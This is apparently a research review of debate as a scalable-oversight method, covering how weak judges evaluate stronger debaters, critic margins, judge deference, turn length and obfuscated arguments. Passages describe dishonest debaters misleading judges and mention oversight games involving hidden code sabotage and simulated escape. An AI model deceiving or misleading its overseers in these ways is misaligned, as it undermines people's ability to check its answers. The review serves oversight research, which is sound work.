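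A better test changes only the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the finished transcripts of the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Its unaided macro-F1 was 0.801, against 0.661 for the original judge, so the margin shrank from 19.5 points to about 5.5. The gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge had less to learn from the critic. Scores after a debate hardly changed, at 0.833 for the weaker judge and 0.837 for the stronger one.

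The judge's prompt had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own before deciding. Removing those instructions raised the weaker judge's unaided score to 0.746 and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points. The instructions had led the judge to reject correct answers, which lowered the baseline and made debate look more useful. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for this pair. They did not repeat the test on ARC-AGI-2, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 could also depend on the prompt. For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered the score in every format, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts the software could not read.

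The margin can only be measured when the critic is free to agree or disagree. If sides are assigned, a debater's position doesn't indicate which answer it would judge correct. Michael, whose own experiments assigned sides, described the format with a free critic as closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate. With assigned sides, an experimenter could instead measure how well the debater model classifies answers outside the debate, but nobody has shown that this predicts the gain.

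### A judge who checks the critic

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection. One of the programming problems asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s as impossible only when it was below n or above the maximum. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. With three nodes the total is at least 5, so the program is wrong to accept s = 3.

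Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem, added a trivial one and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge derived the bound for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program without having to solve the problem.

The gpt-oss pair missed a similar opportunity. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct output is 1. The critic named this input but misstated the program's output. The judge then drew up a table that included a special rule for n = 0, though the program had no such rule, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

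Elasky and colleagues measured how common each kind of behaviour was by having Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning against a questionnaire. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving a puzzle's rule.

| Debater / judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Critic's first speech only | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
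| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges in the first three rows checked nearly every time. The other two checked much less once a critic had spoken. Each figure for the code pairs comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, which is much smaller than the fall from 82% to 31%. A more serious weakness is that one model did all the reviewing and no person verified its labels. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, and a judge could check carefully in those cases but still reach wrong verdicts in others by following the critic.

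A later analysis suggests that some judges did defer to the critic. In the forum post, Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it classifies correctly. Recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. The researchers conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. But questions that the critic gets wrong are also harder, so an independent judge would do worse on them too, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from deference.

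If so, the second condition may matter less than the May paper suggests. A judge who copied the critic every time would get the critic's score, and its gain over judging alone would equal the margin. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores after seeing the critic were within three points of the critic's. Checking the critic would help when the critic is wrong and the judge notices. It would also matter in training, because rewarding a critic for persuading a judge who copies it does little to make the critic accurate.

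### The capability-floor reading

In the first version of the forum post, Elasky and colleagues gave a bolder summary, writing that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. Weak judges failed because they summarised the critic's argument without engaging with it, and they made more logical errors when they did check it. On this reading, a large gap between debaters and judge does not help a judge below the threshold.

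The May data cannot separate this from the two conditions, because both conditions fail in the same two pairs. With only five pairs, a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten by chance, and the researchers considered several measures before choosing the margin. Both logic pairs succeeded and used the most capable models, so the task and the models' general ability could each explain part of the split. Elasky and colleagues call the margin a hypothesis that fits their own experiments.

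The minimum ability a judge needs to benefit from debate is also hard to locate. It cannot be a fixed solve rate, because Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of its problems and didn't. Solve rates on different tasks are not comparable, so experimenters have no definition of the minimum that they could apply in advance. Carro and colleagues found a similar difficulty with stronger judges. In one version of their test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. The two judges started with almost the same accuracy, so experimenters could not have used it to predict which would benefit.

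When Elasky and colleagues rewrote the post in June 2026, they added three sets of olympiad mathematics problems, despite their earlier doubts about such problems, and said that the floor depends on the subject. On the new problems, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, so the pair that had failed on code now appeared to benefit. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so the consultant's speeches had lowered its accuracy and debate had produced no measurable gain over the answer alone. The smaller Qwen pair scored 0.575 after a debate, which was worse than the 0.625 it scored with the answer alone. Whether a judge counts as above the floor therefore depends on whether debate is compared with consultancy or with the answer alone.

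To help separate the two readings, Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, could judge the debates of Qwen3.5-122B, the best critic on code. The margin would probably be large, so the gain should be large if only the margin matters, but small or absent if the judge is below the floor. The debate transcripts already exist, so this test would need only new verdicts. A judge from a different model family would be a useful second test, because the judge and critic in all five pairs came from the same developer and may miss the same errors.

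### What changed between February and May

Three months before the May paper, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks were a repaired version of BigCodeBench and the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easier than ARC-AGI-2. In some conditions one model proposed an answer and another criticised it, and in others two models each proposed an answer. The debaters either gave one speech per turn or generated four and submitted the best. Of the 16 resulting conditions, debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11, tied in four and more accurate in one.

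The worst failures occurred on code tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers. When both had written faulty programs, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after a debate. The researchers suggest that two confident debaters answering each other's objections gave the impression that one of them had to be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the programs, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

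The flaws in BigCodeBench, which Elasky and colleagues later blamed, are probably only part of the explanation. The benchmark in the February post had already been repaired once, after the researchers found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions. Faulty tests also cannot explain the ARC-AGI results, because an answer there is correct only if its grid matches the solution. On ARC-AGI, with one proposer, one critic and one speech per turn, the GPT-5 judge was right 72.6% of the time after a debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

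By May, the researchers had also dropped the format with two proposers, because neither proposer had a reason to engage with the other's answer. This removed the worst cases but doesn't explain the reversal, since the format they kept had also trailed consultancy in February. The switch from accuracy to macro-F1 doesn't explain it either, because the three successful pairs in May also gained in accuracy.

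The models and the difficulty of the tasks are the most likely causes. In February, both GPT-5-mini proposers were correct in 82% of the code rounds, so a critic rarely had an error to find. Debate won in only one condition, the harder puzzles with GPT-5-mini choosing the best of four speeches, where the judge's accuracy was 80.1% against 75.0%. The May pairs that benefited used larger or newer models on harder problems. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies and did not benefit in either, which is consistent with a minimum capability that judges need to benefit from debate, but its critic in May had no advantage over it. Testing the GPT-5 pair on CodeContests+ with the May format would show whether the models or the tasks made the difference.

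### A pre-test for a pair of models

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate, then reading some transcripts. The procedure below follows that advice and adds controls for the problems described above.

1. Draw about 200 questions with known answers from the task, and keep them out of the main experiment. If the critic and the judge differ in correctness on a quarter of the questions, the formula for paired comparisons gives about 190 questions to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy.

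2. Have the proposer answer each question once and save the answers. If nearly all are correct or nearly all are wrong, change the task.

3. Show the judge each question and saved answer, with no speeches, and record whether it accepts the answer. Try at least two prompts and keep the one with the higher macro-F1, so that a bad prompt does not create an artificial gap.

4. Have the critic agree or disagree with the same answers and give its reasons. Calculate its macro-F1 from the four counts, subtract the judge's, and bootstrap the difference. If the interval includes zero, a larger sample or a different pair of models is a better investment than longer debates.

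5. Show the judge each answer again with the critic's first speech. In the May experiment this recovered most of the gain from a full debate. For the larger Qwen pair, steps 3 and 5 together would cost about $7 for 200 problems at the prices Elasky and colleagues recorded, including the critic's speeches but not the initial answers. The same steps cost them about $140 for the 120 puzzles with the Opus pair.

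6. Compare the judge's verdicts when the critic was right with those when it was wrong. To separate deference from difficulty, take answers that the judge classified correctly in step 3 and give it a deliberately false critique of each. A judge who abandons most of its correct verdicts is copying the critic.

7. Read at least 20 transcripts each of wrongly accepted, wrongly rejected, correctly accepted and correctly rejected answers, or all of them where there are fewer. Check whether the judge tested the critic's example against the program or puzzle, and whether its own working is accurate. A table of ticks is not enough, as the gpt-oss judge's invented rule for n = 0 shows.

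8. Record the solve rates, the margin and the results of the false critiques for every pair, including those that fail. Choose pairs for the main experiment that differ in margin while the task and the critic stay the same, which is easiest to arrange by changing only the judge.

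## How debate performs at small and large gaps

An experimenter can widen the gap by hiding information from the judge, using stronger debaters or using a weaker judge. The gain from debate is the judge's accuracy after a debate minus its accuracy alone. If this gain depended only on the size of the gap, it would follow the same curve for all three methods, with a peak at a moderate gap. A stronger judge can gain less and still be more accurate after the debate, because its accuracy alone is higher.

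The 2023 and 2024 experiments used models such as Claude 2, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The reported percentages are out of date, but the comparisons within each experiment are still informative.

### Hiding information from the judge

In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with a hidden text. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens, and argued for assigned answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. To make the debaters persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that a model without the story rated most convincing. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for model judges. With assigned consultants, people scored 78% and the models 54%.

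The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, without using the answer key. Each person judged 47 questions. Some could question the debaters after each round, but this did not make them more accurate. The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, since verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time. In the transcripts behind the wrong verdicts, the researchers most often found that the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

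The most accurate model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters. There was therefore no capability gap, and the whole benefit of debate came from the debaters' access to a story the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the software that marks genuine quotations. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. The experiment is therefore a good model of a judge who can check that a piece of evidence is genuine but can't read all of the evidence, though it poorly represents one who can read everything but doesn't understand it.

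Kenton and colleagues tested both situations later the same year. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated questions from nine tasks before four judges, including a copy of itself. Three tasks had a hidden text. Five had none and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth used images, so only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy answering alone. The p-values give the chance of a difference at least that large if debate had no effect.

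| Judge | Tasks with a hidden text | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. However, all four judges, even Gemma 7B, did better reading the text themselves than with debate, so none of them needed a debater to interpret it. When nothing was hidden, most of the benefit disappeared. On the image task, debate made no clear difference (p = 0.11). Arnesen and colleagues mention a more favourable 2024 result from George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, who found that GPT-3.5 could supervise GPT-4o debaters on knowledge questions. This agrees with the GPT-3.5 row.

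Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison is unfair to debate, because developers train and select models to answer questions directly, which gives them far more practice at answering than at judging an argument between two other models. They suggest training judges on debates before drawing conclusions. When they asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy either stayed the same or fell. They guess that a weak judge who works through the problem independently then ignores better reasoning by the debaters. In the May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, however, debate helped the judges who did their own checking. Both findings could hold if judges benefit from checking a specific objection but not from solving the whole problem again, but nobody has tested that explanation.

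### Strengthening the debaters

Researchers usually measure a debater's strength by how often it wins, which depends on what convinces the judge and not directly on what is true. Stronger debaters therefore might not make the judge more accurate, since persuasive skill could help the debater with the wrong answer as much as the one with the right answer.

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported an early negative result in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. He used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to write convincing opening statements about passages hidden from the judge. The debaters wrote without seeing each other's statements. They won more often as training went on, and more often still when he picked the best of several statements, but he found no strong relation between their strength and the judge's accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when one debater was stronger than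 the other, so the results of an experiment that strengthens only one debater will mostly depend on which side that debater argues.

A year later, three groups found that judges did improve. Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of different strengths from four models, rated them in a tournament, and then had copies of each debater argue against each other with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Stronger debaters were better at arguing for either answer, but the improvement was larger for the correct one. Kenton and colleagues repeated this with five debaters and opening statements only, and found a smaller rise in accuracy on tasks with a hidden text. On tasks without one, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both hardly varied.

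Instead of selecting the best of several speeches, Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on its own debates to win over the judge. Its win rate against other versions from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions about hidden stories rose by four points, although neither the judge nor the debaters received the correct answers during training. Training consultants the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

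The judge in this experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters. Strengthening the debaters brought them closer to the judge's level, so the result is not evidence for a wide capability gap. Only the debaters had the story, so the judge relied on them for evidence from it. They became a better source of evidence with training, quoting 96% more words than at the start. This fits the finding by Khan and colleagues that judges mostly went wrong when the honest debater quoted badly.

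When the judge can already see everything, a stronger debater has less to add. This fits the 2024 GSM8K experiments, where more persuasive debaters did not help the judges. The evidence for strengthening debaters therefore comes almost entirely from experiments in which the judge cannot see the text, mostly using QuALITY. That evidence is also weaker for the strongest debaters because, as Arnesen and colleagues note, it is unclear whether the accuracy measured by Khan and colleagues was still rising for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

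In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the judge became less accurate as consultants, who argue without an opponent, became more persuasive. This happened because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Part of the drop came from the judge, which, according to Arnesen and colleagues, agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. That bias by itself pulls accuracy towards 50%. Arnesen and colleagues trained their own judge on earlier human verdicts to remove the bias, and its accuracy then stayed level as consultants became stronger.

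Engels and colleagues found that debater ratings on TruthfulQA stayed flat as general ability rose, which suggests that strengthening the debater and weakening the judge have different effects. If a debater's general ability makes no difference, a judge does equally well against debaters 100 and 250 points above it, but a weaker judge still lowers the success rate. Two pairs with the same general gap can then have different success rates because one has the better judge. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a logic test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

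Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight in steps succeeds less often as the gap grows. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding sabotage hidden in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. Comparing these rates directly is misleading, because random guessing wins half of all debates and almost none of the other games. Engels and colleagues say the curve for debate levels off near 50% for this reason. A rate of 51.7% is barely above chance, so debate achieved almost nothing at this gap.

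The estimate for a 400-point gap also extrapolates the fitted lines beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models listed are 274 points apart. Each dataset had only 20 questions, so the result for any one pair of models is very rough, with a standard error of 11 percentage points at a true rate of 50%. The general pattern across many pairs is more reliable, but the exact rate at which success falls is not.

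### Changing the judge

A stronger judge is generally more accurate on the same debates. Khan and colleagues showed one set of debates to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate whichever model was debating. This doesn't show which judge gained most from debate, since a stronger judge might also have been more accurate without it.

A stronger judge can raise or lower the gain from debate, depending on what it has become better at. Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well as the debaters, by showing it debates along with the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second copy, given the same training without the debates, stayed at about 67%, so the gain from having the debaters' statements grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points. In the judge swap by Elasky and colleagues, a more capable judge cut the gain from 14.0 points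 to 3.3 because it could solve more problems without the debaters. Radhakrishnan's judge could not read the stories under debate, so training made it better at weighing the debaters' statements but no better at answering without them.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the widest comparison of judges so far. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known technologies. One false statement, for example, treated supersonic passenger aircraft as something that never got past research. Claude Opus 4.5 debated every pair, with three speeches of at most 100 words on each side. Nothing was hidden from the judges, who chose a statement before the debate and again after it. The table gives the results for people and for the models that judged without instructions about what to believe.

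| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |

Only the changes for people, Gemma and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, but the drops could be due to chance. The result for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) is less secure than it looks because the test for single judges treats all verdicts as independent, even though the judges saw each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

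The gain for people is probably real but smaller than 16 points. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic. Most groups therefore started close to 50% accuracy, but the group in the table happened to start at 41.3%. Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. In those verdicts, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points. With a consultant instead of a debate, people's accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

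How much a judge gains depends heavily on where it starts. Let a be the judge's accuracy alone, c the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the debate overturns. Then

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × h

Suppose a debate corrects 40% of a judge's errors and overturns 10% of its correct answers. A judge that is right 60% of the time alone gains 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. At the same rates, a judge that is right 85% of the time alone loses 2.5 points. For that judge to break even, the share of errors corrected must be nearly six times the share of correct answers overturned.

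If a debate confuses a judge so much that it picks at random, c and h are both 0.5 and the gain is 0.5 − a. Gemma-3-4B would lose 22 points this way, close to the 25 it actually lost, so reading the debate seems to have removed the benefit of what it knew. People who start at 41.3% would gain almost 9 points by picking at random, which is another reason not to rely on the 16-point figure alone. But people in the two further groups started above 50% and still improved, so confusion can't explain their gains.

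Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a true or false general belief in their instructions, to imitate people's preconceptions. Debate often pushed the judge further towards the belief it had been given. GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief were right 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% after it, although debate had made the same model more accurate without such instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Both models saw the same debates and were mostly wrong before them, so the difference is probably in how each responds to arguments against the belief it was given. A model following an instruction differs from a person who holds a belief, and the people in this study were much easier to correct.

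### Letting the models agree

One way to help weak judges who cannot decide a debate is to give them less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a cooperative format with debate on 620 hard questions from three sets of expert-level exams. Two strong models disagreed on each question, and exactly one was right. In the debate, each model defended its own answer for five turns. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the transcript and answered the question.

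The judge's average accuracy was 19.6% alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% with the cooperative format. Most of the gain from debate comes from narrowing the options. Alone, the judge had to choose among all the answers on the exam, but after the debate it chose between two candidates, one of which was correct, so guessing at random would have given 50%. The judge scored 57.0% with double consultancy, also over five turns, so letting the models answer each other lowered accuracy by about eight points.

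The cooperative format beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of exam, judge and pair of models, and in eight of them the margin was too large to put down to chance. It did so largely by making the judge unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues write the accuracy of the format as approximately

accuracy = P(agree on the right answer) + P(still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right one of two disputed answers. After a debate the models always still disagree, so accuracy is just q. With cooperation, the models agreed on 607 of 619 questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted all but two of the answers they agreed on. The 62.1% is in effect the rate at which the two models talked each other into the truth. Always siding with the better of the two models would have scored 64.6%.

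This works only if the models are honest. Jiang and colleagues say they assume this, and that neither format protects a judge from a deceptive model. But debate gives one model a reason to expose the other, and the cooperative format does not. Their formal argument that cooperation suits weak judges also assumes that q starts at one half for a judge with no ability and rises from there. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.7% and 32.6% after debates on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three exams, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

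For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues varied the judge by adding GPT-4 and ranking the three judges on each exam by their accuracy alone. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the lowest-ranked judges, but lost by 3.7 points with the middle-ranked judges and 2.8 with the highest-ranked. The judge hardly affects the result of cooperation, so this pattern mainly means that debate worked better with the better judges, which fits the idea that a judge needs some minimum ability.

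However, the ranking of the judges by ability is uncertain. On the graduate-level science questions, which have four options, the two original judges scored 24.6% and 26.2% alone, and guessing gives 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tiny Gemma-3-4B outscored GPT-4o-mini by 20.5% to 11.4% on 88 questions. Scores this close to guessing are weak evidence of which judge is more able. The results for the other pair of models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, can't test the trend because the judges' abilities hardly varied on that pair's questions. Cooperation won in all six combinations with that pair.

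### Does one curve fit?

The right-hand column of the table from Kenton and colleagues matches the predicted curve most closely. Debate hurt the weakest judge, helped a judge of moderate strength and hurt the judge that equalled the debaters. But little evidence supports the middle of this curve. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges, so they amount to one point on it, and only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited. Its p-value was 0.037, above the 0.0125 threshold that a strict correction for testing four judges would require.

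The size of the gap may not explain the weakest judge's failure either. Gemma 7B seems to have been bad at using debates, since it could not benefit from them even when the debaters had a text that it had never seen but could understand when given it.

Newer results fit a single curve less well. Carro and colleagues regard people and the small open models as the judges furthest below Claude Opus 4.5, yet people became more accurate and the small models became less accurate. A curve drawn against the judges' starting accuracy fits no better, since GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o started within two points of one another and ended with very different accuracies. The poor fit could be due to how Carro and colleagues estimated the gaps, since they inferred them from public leaderboards and did not measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 knew the topics. But the May 2026 experiment measured the gap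 on the task itself, and two pairs with solve-rate gaps of 8.5 and 50 points both gained 14 points.

The task affects how well debate works at least as much as the judge does. When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking debated graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, picked the right answer 69.2% of the time. With the same judge and debaters, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was 32.6%. Without debate, the judge's accuracy differed by only about five points between the two sets. The gap between the judge's and debaters' unaided accuracy does not predict how misleading the debates on Humanity's Last Exam were.

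The formula for the gain helps to explain why the gain rises and then falls as the gap widens in some experiments but not in others. If c and h stay the same, a weaker judge always gains more, because it has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The gain falls as the gap widens only if the judge gets worse at handling arguments, so that debates correct fewer of its errors or overturn more of its correct answers. When this happens depends on the judge and the task, including whether the judge can check the decisive point, for example against a quotation or a test case, and whether it does check it. The gain also disappears when the debaters have no knowledge that the judge lacks, which the critic-judge margin is meant to detect. At a moderate gap, the debaters tend to have such knowledge and the judge tends to handle their arguments well enough to benefit, but both conditions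 can also hold at a large gap or fail at a small one.

A direct test would give one set of finished debates to five or more judges from the same model family, then keep one judge fixed and change the debaters. If only the size of the gap matters, widening it by a given amount should change the gain equally whether the judge is weaker or the debaters are stronger. The results of Engels and colleagues suggest that it won't. The test should use at least two tasks. One could be the graduate-level science questions that Kenton and colleagues used both with and without a hidden explanatory article, since running both versions would show how much of the gain comes from the article. The experimenter should report c and h separately for each judge, because a gain of zero can mean that the judge ignored the debate or that it often changed its answer, for the worse as often as for the better.

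## Changing the number of turns without training the debaters

Most debate experiments fix the length in advance, usually at two or three rounds, and study something else. A debate can be longer in several ways, and researchers who change all of them at once can't tell which one mattered. This makes length harder to test than it looks. It seems easier to change than the capability gap because the experimenter only has to alter a number.

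### What "longer" can mean

The number of turns determines how often a debater can answer the opponent, and the number of words per turn limits the length of each answer. Multiplying the two gives the total number of words the judge has to read. In some debates the experimenter sets the number of turns beforehand, while in others the judge decides when to stop or the debaters agree to stop.

Khan and colleagues limited each speech to 150 words, so their two debaters could use up to 900 words in three rounds and 300 in one. If judges did better after three rounds than after one, the cause could be the replies or the 600 extra words of quotation and argument. An experimenter can separate the two by comparing three rounds of 150-word speeches with one round of 450-word speeches. Both transcripts have 900 words, but only the three-round debate contains replies.

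If the limit on speech length is too low, extra rounds will seem to help merely because a debater needs several turns to finish one point. Michael and colleagues tried several limits in pilots and settled on 750 characters per speech, of which 250 could be quotation. Debaters did not always use the extra space when the limit was higher, and they sometimes struggled to make a complete argument when it was lower.

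In their main experiment, the judge decided when to stop and paid a small penalty for continuing:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 90% sure gains on average from another round if it would raise that confidence to 92%. In some pilots, debates continued until both debaters agreed to stop. Those debates often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how clear the case was to someone who hadn't read the story. Others became repetitive, because the debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough.

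Letting the judge decide when to end a debate is realistic, but comparing short debates with long ones then doesn't isolate the effect of length. Judges stop early when the case is clear, so the long debates contain more of the hard questions and could end in more wrong verdicts even if every extra round helped. For an ablation, the experimenter has to set the length, either by assigning lengths at random or by running every question at every length.

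### Cutting a debate short and announcing a short one

An experimenter can create a one-round debate by running three rounds and showing the judge only the first, or by telling the debaters at the start that there will be only one. Cutting a finished transcript needs no new speeches and keeps the first speeches identical, so any systematic difference in verdicts comes from the later rounds. However, the debaters wrote those first speeches expecting to continue. They may have saved a good quotation for later, which makes the short debate look worse than one planned for a single round. They may also have avoided a false claim because the opponent would have exposed it, which makes the short debate look better.

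Michael and colleagues think the threat of a reply matters. In their debates another round was always possible, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. When debaters know which speech is the last, they can use it to make an unsupported claim that nobody can answer. People who debate repeatedly can learn to exploit this. A prompted model's only information about the debate's length comes from its prompt, so the threat probably has less effect on models that haven't been trained on the outcomes of debates.

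The order of speaking matters for the same reason. In a sequential debate, one side reads the other's latest speech before answering and so has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's speech until the next round, so a single round contains no rebuttal. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings to stop the first speaker from framing the debate, and to make the dishonest debater invent an account without first reading the honest one. Later speeches were sequential, which made the exchange easier to follow. The judge saw the speeches only once both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have revealed who they were.

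Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns, so having the last word seems to have mattered little for prompted models. But their judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the transcript, more so in debates than in other formats. Randomising the order keeps this bias from helping the correct side on average. Adding a single turn to a sequential debate also changes who speaks last, so it is better to add whole rounds.

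### The theoretical case for more turns

Irving and colleagues drew their argument for long debates from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. For example, suppose the judge of a debate about chess knows the rules but can't plan ahead, and debater A claims that White can force checkmate in one move. A names the move and the judge checks the board. If the claim is mate in two, A names White's first move, B tries to refute A by choosing Black's best defence, and A names White's second move. The judge still only has to check the final board. Each further pair of turns lets the judge confirm a forced win that is one move longer.

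In the formal version, the judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that its calculation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Without help, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. One statement from a debater extends this to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With n statements from alternating debaters, the judge can solve the problems in the nth level of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, the judge can solve all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that these classes keep getting larger, but nobody has proved it.

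This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never misreads the final board. It also guarantees a gain from extra turns only on questions with the back-and-forth structure of a chess game. The claim that a program works on every input is simpler, because one failing input refutes it and a critic can name that input in one turn. Further turns matter only if the judge can't work out what the program prints for that input, or what it should print.

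### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a practical limit of debate when people at OpenAI debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. As Michael and colleagues recount, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew that the argument was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

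Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If it challenges one random step per turn, it has only a 5% chance of finding the error in ten turns. It could instead tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. The judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart, and a few more turns will hardly help.

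Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, an honest estimator could give each of the 200 steps a probability of 99.5%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the error.

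The example also shows that small differences in the estimates can change the judge's decision. If the estimator gives each step 99.9%, the chance that they are all true rises to 82%, and the judge would accept the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only under a stability assumption, which in effect requires true answers to have supporting arguments that don't depend on such small differences. It is unknown whether most hard questions have such arguments.

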